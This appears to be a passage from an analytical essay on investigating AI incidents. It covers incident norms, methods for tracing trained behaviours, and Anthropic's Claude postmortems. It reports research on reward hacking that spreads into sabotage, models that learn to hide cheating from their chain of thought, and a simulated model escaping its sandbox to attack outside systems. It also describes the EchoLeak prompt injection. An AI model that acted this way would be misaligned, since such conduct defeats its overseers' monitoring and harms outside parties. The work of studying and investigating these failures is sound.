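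Aviation adds three things to the practice of Google's engineers. The investigators come from outside the organisations they examine. Laws and treaty rules protect what witnesses say, so a promise of fair treatment doesn't rest on the goodwill of one employer, though the protection has limits. And the organisation that gets a recommendation owes a written answer to somebody it does not control. Google does better on speed and on follow-up work with checkable end states. Taken together, the two traditions give a fuller version of the eight norms:

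1. **Triggers set beforehand.** The written criteria cover near misses as well as accidents.
2. **A dated timeline of events and of who knew what.** It shows what each person involved had seen or been told at the moment of each decision.
3. **Causes traced past the last person's act.** The account follows the conditions behind the act up to management and the rules.
4. **Why the checks missed it.** Every alarm, test or review that should have caught the problem gets its own explanation, including any that had been switched off.
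5. **Fixes with owners and dates.** An outsider can verify that each one is finished, and a refusal to carry one out comes with written reasons.
6. **Wide publication.** The account reaches everyone who could meet the same hazard, competitors included, with facts kept apart from interpretation and in time to be useful.
7. **Nobody punished for an honest error.** People know beforehand who will judge whether an error was honest.
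8. **Independent investigators with access to preserved evidence.** They have no stake in the answer, they can examine the original records, and they control what they publish.

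## Why is a model's misbehaviour harder to trace than an outage?

When a service fails after an update, engineers have a dependable way to find the change that broke it. They list the differences between the broken version and the last one that worked. Rolling back to the working version ends the outage and confirms that the cause is on the list. They then reproduce the failure on a test machine and bisect the list, building a version with half of the changes, checking whether it fails, and repeating this on the half that must contain the fault.

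Suppose a release contains ten changes, added in a known order, and one of them alone breaks the service. Engineers first test a version with only changes one to five, which shows them which half contains the fault. Each further test cuts the remaining list roughly in half, so they need at most four tests to find the faulty change. It is often a few dozen lines of code, and they can usually find the mistake by reading it.

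This works because the test gives the same result every time, one change is enough to cause the failure, intermediate versions are easy to build, and everyone agrees that a crashed server has failed. Investigators can't safely assume any of these conditions when they trace a trained behaviour.

### Where the procedure fails

Because a model's replies vary by chance, engineers have to compare failure rates. To illustrate the cost, suppose the old version of a coding assistant passes 70% of its test tasks and the new version passes 67%. The engineers want only a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing the drop when it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

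n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,750.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the two chosen probabilities. The middle bracket measures how widely the results scatter. The denominator is the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many runs.

Bisection multiplies the number of runs needed. Testing four intermediate versions against the old one takes nearly 19,000 runs, and each test still has a one-in-five chance of missing a real drop. If the first of the ten changes caused the drop, every version the engineers test includes that change, and the chance that all four tests detect the drop is only about 41%.

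Engineers can test each intermediate version when the changes are in a system prompt, because swapping one prompt for another takes seconds. When the changes are in post-training, each intermediate version requires a new training run, and developers often put many such changes into one release. Training also involves randomness, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained five copies of a model by the same procedure, and their scores on the same measure of misconduct ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Engineers can reduce that uncertainty only by training more copies, not by questioning one copy more often.

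Changes can also interact. If a developer can include or leave out each of ten changes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and if any combination might matter, no single test rules out half of them. Even if only pairs matter, there are 45 pairs. Bisection gives a misleading answer in such cases, with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose changes three and eight cause a behaviour only when they occur together. Engineers who add the changes in order see the behaviour appear with change eight and blame that change. If they had added the changes in reverse order, they would have blamed change three. OpenAI offered a similar explanation in 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the company thought changes which "looked beneficial individually" might have led to the flattery when combined.

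A habit such as flattery is spread across many weights that also serve the model's other abilities, so even a successful search doesn't lead to a line of code that an engineer could read and delete.

Disagreement about what counts as a failure also makes testing harder. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for odd behaviour in commercial models. In one example, Google's Gemini 3 analysed a user's code and dismissed the distressed personal comments in it. Murray and colleagues count this as a failure, but someone who uses the model only to review code might prefer it. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, and its scores determined the failure rate. A bisection needs a pass or fail result at each step, so it can't work without a rubric that people accept.

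### Training again without the suspected cause

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is ablation, which means removing one component, repeating the process without it, and measuring again. This takes little work for components outside the weights, such as the software around the model, which Anthropic examined this way in April 2026. But ablating training data requires training another model.

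Murray and colleagues traced a false answer to the training data of Tülu 3, a chat model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes all of that data. The model could deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a user asked when he did so. One dataset in the post-training mix, with about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of these prompts ask when somebody invented a thing he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample answers say that he didn't. The model had apparently learned to deny the claim in any question of that form.

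To check, the researchers trained models with varying numbers of these 250 examples and of new examples that accept a true invention. Removing denials and adding acceptances each made the models less likely to reject true facts, and every model still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time. Removing the 11,000-prompt dataset also made models deny true facts less often. That dataset had trained them to disagree with users more generally, which added to the effect of the invention questions.

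These experiments give about as clear causal evidence as one can get on a trained behaviour, but they cover only training on sample answers and leave out the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Murray and colleagues have preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen a behaviour the model has already learned. To get equally clear evidence about a large commercial model, a company would have to repeat much of the model's post-training several times, so it would probably test a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

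Ablation also needs a suspected cause, and the real one may look unrelated to the failure. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and it began giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. Reward hacking can have the same effect. This is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research too. An investigator who started from the sabotage would have had little reason to suspect the coding tasks.

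Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They trained copies of it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. The prompts included hints about how to cheat. For comparison, they trained other copies with the loopholes closed, using five training runs for each condition. They then measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as copies learned to cheat, but not in copies that never learned.

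They also trained copies with an extra instruction in the prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable. These copies still cheated, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of the copies that never learned to cheat. The loophole's effect depended on one sentence of context, and bisection fails on this kind of interaction. Jose and Stastny note that another team, Golechha and colleagues, repeated the original experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit from the extra instruction. An ablation can show what a change did to one model in one set-up, but the result may differ for the next model.

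Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a much larger version for *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments that they knew to be open to cheating, then put it through simulations of cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out in 2026. The trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, while the version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of the cheating from that of the rest of the training, which is why Jose and Stastny's copies with closed loopholes matter. Qi, Wright and colleagues draw the "tentative conclusion" that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents, which is fair given that they ran a simulation and created the suspected cause on purpose.

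### From the behaviour back to the training examples

Training-data attribution tries to find suspects by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The theory asks what would happen if one example, z, counted slightly more in training. If φ measures the behaviour and w is the weight given to the example, the effect is approximately

dφ/dw = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

Here θ* is the trained weights. The last term, ∇ℓ, gives the direction in which the example pushes those weights, and ∇φ gives the direction that increases the behaviour. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around θ* and corrects for the other examples' opposing effect on the weights. Calculating H exactly for a language model takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it.

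Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) tested how good such estimates are. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test completions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by estimated influence, removed a fifth, and trained again. For each way of choosing the fifth, they trained twelve models to average out randomness between training runs.

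| What the researchers removed | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The estimates are informative, since removing the examples that a separate harm classifier rated worst made no significant difference. But the method's best selection of examples to remove reduced the problem by only five percentage points. The rankings also worked best on the model that produced them. Across the Qwen and Llama families, the researchers found that different models' rankings broadly matched on which examples were harmful but differed on which mattered most. Findings from an investigation of one model's training data therefore may not apply to its successor.

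Murray and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no gradients. A language model describes every training example in short phrases. Given a reply with an unwanted feature, the tool finds the 1,000 sample answers that most resemble that feature and counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3 often answered formally worded questions with computer code, and 831 of the 1,000 matches had elaborate vocabulary in the prompt. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those appearances are in one coding dataset. This kind of result shows only a correlation until somebody retrains the model without the data to test the cause. Both methods also require the full training data, which most companies don't publish, so in practice only the developer can use them on a commercial model.

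### Comparing the model before and after training

Researchers also use a set of methods called model diffing to look for what training changed inside a model. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. Researchers train a second network to express these as combinations of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, which makes it easier to spot features that only one of them has. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress such a feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

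*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tried this on ten small models, of one to nine billion parameters, that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief. The method reliably found internal directions that caused the quirk and could be used to reduce it. These conditions were favourable, because narrow training leaves unusually clear marks (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025), whereas a commercial release combines many kinds of training. *Diff Mining* (2026), which proposes a simpler method, criticises earlier ones as either too expensive or poor at interpreting more complex training.

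Diffing can also find real changes but miss the one that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods on a model deliberately trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that the model now gave shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. An investigator who didn't already know about the assumption would have had no reason to keep looking. The same methods did find undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Gemini, so they can be useful for noticing that something changed.

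Some apparent differences between two versions of a model come from the method used to compare them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a toy model in which researchers knew exactly which features the two versions shared. A misleading gap between shared and exclusive features appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 underlying factors, and it disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. A genuine difference may also reflect the text that researchers ran through the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, describes introducing the new data and the new model in separate stages, so that researchers can tell which of them produced a feature. These comparisons require access to the weights of both versions, considerable computing power and specialist staff.

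### Reading the record of a run

Many failures now involve agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent leaves a log, and reading it is the easiest way to begin an investigation. OpenAI relied heavily on log reviews in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A log can show where a run went wrong, but finding that point is harder than one might expect.

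Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several such errors, only the earliest counted. The labelling took about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

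The researchers then had language models do the same job. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. In another method, based on bisection, a model read the log, decided which half contained the mistake, and repeated this on that half. On logs from automatically generated systems, it found the exact step about 20% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. Engineers bisecting a release can test each half by running it, but half a log can't be run, so the model had to judge each half by reading it.

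Later methods do better. On the same data, *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of the logs from generated systems and 29.1% of those from a human-designed system, whose logs tend to be much longer. Longer logs are closer to what an investigator would face in a serious incident. Hand-labelled collections remain small because, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out, tracing long runs by hand is expensive and people do it inconsistently. The collections that *CatchBench* (2026) lists hold around 200 failures each.

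One way around the labelling problem is to create failures with a known cause. The benchmark Who&When Pro was made by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs the agent's reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. A high score on such data may show little about how well a method traces real incidents, which have no inserted error.

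Zhang and colleagues did find that their methods were more reliable across many logs. All three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. This helps a developer decide which component to improve, but a postmortem concerns a single incident, where the methods are weakest. Even a correct answer identifies only the step at which the run went wrong. An explanation of why the weights made that step likely would have to come from the other methods.

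### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Allspaw's method and the Überlingen inquiry both depended on testimony from the people involved. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a user can always ask a model afterwards why it did something, but these explanations may not be reliable as testimony.

A model's chain of thought can contain evidence of misbehaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by a research institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, quotes a finding by a researcher named Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, so an investigator would find none in more than a quarter of them. Similarly, OpenAI researchers consider reasoning that mentions the grader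 (the program or model that scores an answer) to be evidence that a model is seeking reward, but a poor measure of how often this happens, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it.

Training can make a model's misbehaviour harder to trace. In research that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising a model for thinking about cheating sometimes taught it to cheat without writing those thoughts down. An innocent chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't cheat, though one that describes a plan to cheat is still decent evidence that it did.

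Explanations the model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. It generates them the same way as any other text, and post-training has rewarded it for sounding helpful and reasonable. The cause may also be impossible to find from the conversation. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. If someone had asked Tülu 3 why it denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod, no sensible answer would have mentioned 250 questions about inventions in its training data.

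Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's stated views predict its behaviour. Before the training that rewarded cheating, they trained some copies of the model on about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. These copies described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. After learning to cheat, they still scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every copy that had learned to cheat without the documents. If their stated view had governed their behaviour, the documents should have stopped cheating from leading to wider misconduct, as the extra instruction in the prompt had.

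Investigators of model failures do have one advantage over accident investigators, who cannot repeat the event they are studying. Nobody could rerun the controller's night at Überlingen with the telephones working. If a developer has kept the weights, prompts and settings, it can put the model back in the same situation a thousand times, with one email or instruction changed, and count how often the failure recurs. These tests are better evidence of what influenced the model than the model's own account.

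### Is there a root cause?

Google writes "root cause(s)", and experiments on models justify the plural even more strongly than outages do. A common test for a cause is whether the failure would have happened without it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the loopholes prevented the wider misconduct, and so did adding one instruction. An investigator could call either the loopholes or the missing instruction the root cause, and would probably pick whichever was easier to fix.

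In other cases the test finds no cause at all. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Removing almost any example, or most groups of examples, would therefore not prevent the failure, although the bad advice as a whole plainly caused it. Asking which example was the root cause has no useful answer. Logs present a similar difficulty. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though each began with a single planted error. Zhang and colleagues get one answer per log only because they chose to count the earliest decisive error. That is reasonable for scoring, but an investigator who did the same would never ask why the later checks failed.

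Some failures have one dominant source, as the coding dataset full of formal vocabulary shows, and Murray and colleagues report that the causes they traced were often simple. So a company has good reason to look for a single cause but should not feel obliged to announce one. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents in which its models were involved in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "could not identify a single root cause." Instead, it hypothesised, with some evidence, that newer training environments explain why what it calls biased reasoning has declined across its models. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe, and said that it had added tests for these behaviours.

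A postmortem on a model's misbehaviour can reasonably report "no single root cause", because that may accurately describe the evidence. It may also mean that nobody looked very hard. Readers can tell which if the company lists the contributing causes and explains how it tested each one, whether by retraining, by replaying the incident or only by reading the log.

### A framework for incidents involving agents

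Ezell and colleagues propose a systematic way to make such a list, adapted from accident analysis and in particular from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use. That system sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, unsafe supervision, and influences from the wider organisation. Their own framework has three classes: system factors, which make a kind of failure likely; contextual factors, which trigger it on a particular occasion; and cognitive errors, which are the visible mistakes that result.

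| Class | What it covers | Records that help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, harness | System prompts, harness logs, documentation, a log of changes to each version |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information that reached the agent | User prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
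| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action | Chains of thought, replies, actions |

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, which could be addressed by blocking it. A harness that doesn't filter such text is a system factor, which could be addressed by adding a filter. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" is only a label for behaviour that investigators can observe, not a claim that a model thinks as a person does.

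The framework has no real counterpart to aviation's two upper levels. It covers design choices but has no class for the manager who approved a release or the deadline that shortened the testing. An investigator using it on the Überlingen collision would have found the faulty telephone but might have had no class for the managers who tolerated a single controller at night. Ezell and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive, so users could add such a class, and they should if they want to trace causes past the last act.

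Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential information, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the harness had caught neither the instructions nor the outgoing data. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. These two failures would need different fixes. To tell which one occurred, an investigator would need the prompts, the chain of thought and the log of changes to Copilot's defences.

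Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what a company should keep. The report should include the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings such as the degree of randomness, a description of the tools, and logs without personal details. The company should keep the complete logs with timestamps, the log of changes for every version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, the company should also be able to give investigators secure access to the model and the software that runs it as an agent, so they can replay what happened.

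Keeping records of a model's runs conflicts with users' privacy and costs money. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' prompts and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want such an agreement, but if an agent fails while working for one of them, the developer may have no record of the run.

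## How good are the postmortems when the fault is in the software around the model?

When a fault lies outside a model's weights, engineers can use the ordinary methods of reliability engineering. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers defects in the software that serves its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. Both have much the same form as Google's postmortems, so it's fair to judge them by the same norms.

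### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and at first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three unrelated faults that overlapped in time.

On 5 August the router began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and the share grew to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, it tended to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, but some had far more trouble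 than others, so their reports contradicted each other.

On 25 August a misconfiguration on the servers with Google's chips caused what Anthropic calls output corruption. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

### The workaround that hid a bug

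The remaining fault involved the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. To choose the next token, the serving software normally ranks the candidates by probability and keeps only the top ones, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. A model is too big for one chip, so many chips have to combine their results to rank the candidates. The fault developed in four steps.

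1. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the ranking when they had set the randomness to zero. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025 they traced this to rounding. The model calculates its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler was converting some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers for speed. Suppose one operation sets a cut-off at the top token's 32-bit probability, 0.3012, and another compares the 16-bit version, which rounds to about 0.3008. The best token then misses its own cut-off.
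3. On 26 August they released a rewrite that fixed the rounding. They removed the workaround, since they believed they had dealt with its cause.
4. The ranking also relied on a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this as well.

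The engineers explained the rounding problem correctly but wrongly treated this confirmed cause as the only one. To rule out others, they would have had to compare the new code, without the workaround, against a slower exact ranking at many batch sizes.

The bug was hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic then switched to the exact ranking, which turned out to reduce speed much less than it once had.

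### Why the 2025 checks failed

Anthropic is frank about why its checks missed the problem. It tests new versions on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first, but its evaluations missed what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it still passes the test, but a user watching it work sees the quality drop. The evaluations were also noisy, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

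Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not look at many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Anthropic promised to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening these rules.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a sharper criticism from Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter. He noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so it could demonstrate the bug but not run as a regular automated test, and that the promised fixes were mostly more evaluations. Hearn had seen only the code Anthropic published, but his criticism is a good one, because a test can check directly whether a ranking contains the most probable token, without grading thousands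 of replies.

Customers learned about the faults over several notices. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early one about a faulty release that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, described two further bugs on 9 September and, on 12 September, promised a postmortem. The 9 September notice listed the routing error as resolved, but according to the postmortem, published on 17 September, the fix did not fully reach Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

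### One bug and two decisions

In 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the harness, only one of which contained a bug.

The lowered reasoning default was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. In February Anthropic set it to high for the new Opus 4.6, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and announced the change in a dialog in the product. Most users kept the default and many thought Claude had become less intelligent, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic had seen the loss of quality in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

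The length limit was also deliberate, but Anthropic did not foresee its effect on performance. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

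Anthropic does not name that evaluation or give the number of runs, and reliably detecting a drop of this size can take several thousand runs of each version. If the engineers tested many lines on many evaluations, some would show a 3% drop by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting a sentence takes almost no effort, so acting on the result was sensible even if it was uncertain.

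Anthropic opens the postmortem by saying that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but for a month Anthropic had knowingly given Claude Code customers a slightly less capable default in exchange for speed. It would have been clearer to say so next to the assurance.

### A bug that passed every test

The caching bug was an ordinary software defect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores the processed conversation, because processing it again is slow and expensive, and discards the stored copy after the user has been inactive for some time. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change for sessions idle for more than an hour. When the user came back, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, to make the first request cheaper, and then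 send the full history as before.

Once triggered, the bug removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost its reasoning about the current task. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the servers also had to process the conversation again because each request no longer matched the stored copy, which would explain separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

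The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

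Anthropic also blames the bug's narrow conditions. It affected only sessions that a user had left idle, which the company calls a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) doubts that such sessions are rare. He had 11 of them open as he wrote, and estimates that he spends more time working in old sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but many people leave a coding session idle over lunch. A test for this feature should at least have resumed an idle session and checked several turns later that the reasoning was still there.

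After the incident, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the related code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tool would have stopped the release, because Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the tool raises.

### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

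Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. In early April, before Anthropic's postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of her team's transcripts on Claude Code's GitHub page. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), its main finding was that Claude had shifted from reading files before acting to editing first. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) adds that reading before edits fell by 70%.

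InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes. They do, but the timing doesn't fit. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo's team noticed the decline from February, while the earliest of Anthropic's three changes came on 4 March. The length limit arrived after her report, and the caching bug could have affected only the last days of her data. The lowered default effort level is also a weak candidate, because *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a detailed blog post on the affair, reports her reply that her team had been running at maximum effort without any improvement.

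Anthropic made two other changes in February. It released Opus 4.6, so her January sessions must have run on an earlier model. It also introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think on each turn. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, mentioned adaptive thinking in his reply to the report on 6 April, but adaptive thinking does not appear in the postmortem seventeen days later.

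Cherny also pointed out a weakness in the analysis. On 5 March Anthropic began hiding the model's thinking from users by default, so later transcripts didn't include it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model was thinking less. A commenter who claimed to have written the report replied that it had also measured thinking from before the change. The objection doesn't affect the counts of files read and edited, since the transcripts still recorded tool calls. But Claude wrote the report, and the data came from a single team doing demanding work, so the report is good evidence that something changed for that team and much weaker evidence of why.

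Hours later a user posted the identifiers of five sessions, and Cherny read the sessions. All had been running at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was probably allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off while the team investigated. One user reported a huge improvement from this, but the user who had supplied the sessions reported more failures. Five transcripts can't settle the question, but they led the company to a specific hypothesis within a day, which shows how much the privacy rules had hindered the investigators in 2025.

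### Users who felt dismissed

Anthropic closed Laurenzo's report as completed during this exchange. Some users accused Cherny of conceding a fault on a forum while denying it on the official page. Another user defended him, noting that new data had come in during the five hours between his two comments. Cherny probably acted in good faith, but the report stayed closed while users were still waiting for an answer about adaptive thinking.

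*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Several customers told it publicly that they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, saying it had documented the technical causes in full. A software consultancy manager quoted by LeadDev welcomed the postmortem's specific commitments but said developers most need early notice that a company is looking into a problem, even before it knows the cause.

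Anthropic deserves some sympathy, because users often complain about declining models without good reason, and its own tests looked normal. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that a daily benchmark by Marginlab also showed normal performance at about the time Laurenzo posted. In January a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, had criticised an outside tracker for running only 50 tasks once a day. At that rate, detecting a drop of three percentage points could take about 75 days.

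### Would the 2025 fixes have caught the 2026 faults?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its live systems, and better tools for investigating user complaints. These were reasonable responses to faults on its servers. But the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so an evaluation that sent questions straight to the API would have missed them.

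Even an evaluation of Claude Code itself would have missed the caching bug if it started a new session for each task, as evaluations normally do. It could have detected the lowered reasoning default, but the company already knew about that loss and accepted it. The length limit is the only change that a more sensitive evaluation should have caught, and broader tests did find the problem once somebody ran them. So the fix promised in September 2025 either did not yet cover system prompts by April or was not sensitive enough.

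The promise about user complaints seems to have helped least. In both postmortems, Anthropic says early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The routing error lasted 30 days and the lowered default lasted 34. Anthropic did not review its 2025 promises in the 2026 postmortem, so readers can't tell whether it failed to keep them or kept them and found they weren't enough.

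On 26 January 2026 the company introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness, which it rolled back two days later. Thariq of the Claude Code team announced this in a few sentences on Hacker News. A fuller inquiry might have led the company to test the harness more thoroughly before March.

The April promises fit the faults better. Anthropic says more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, which addresses the failed reproduction. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and continue with ablations. It will release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a waiting period. Only the waiting period and gradual release would have helped with a trade-off like the lowered default, and only if someone had decided beforehand what level of complaints would be enough to reverse it.

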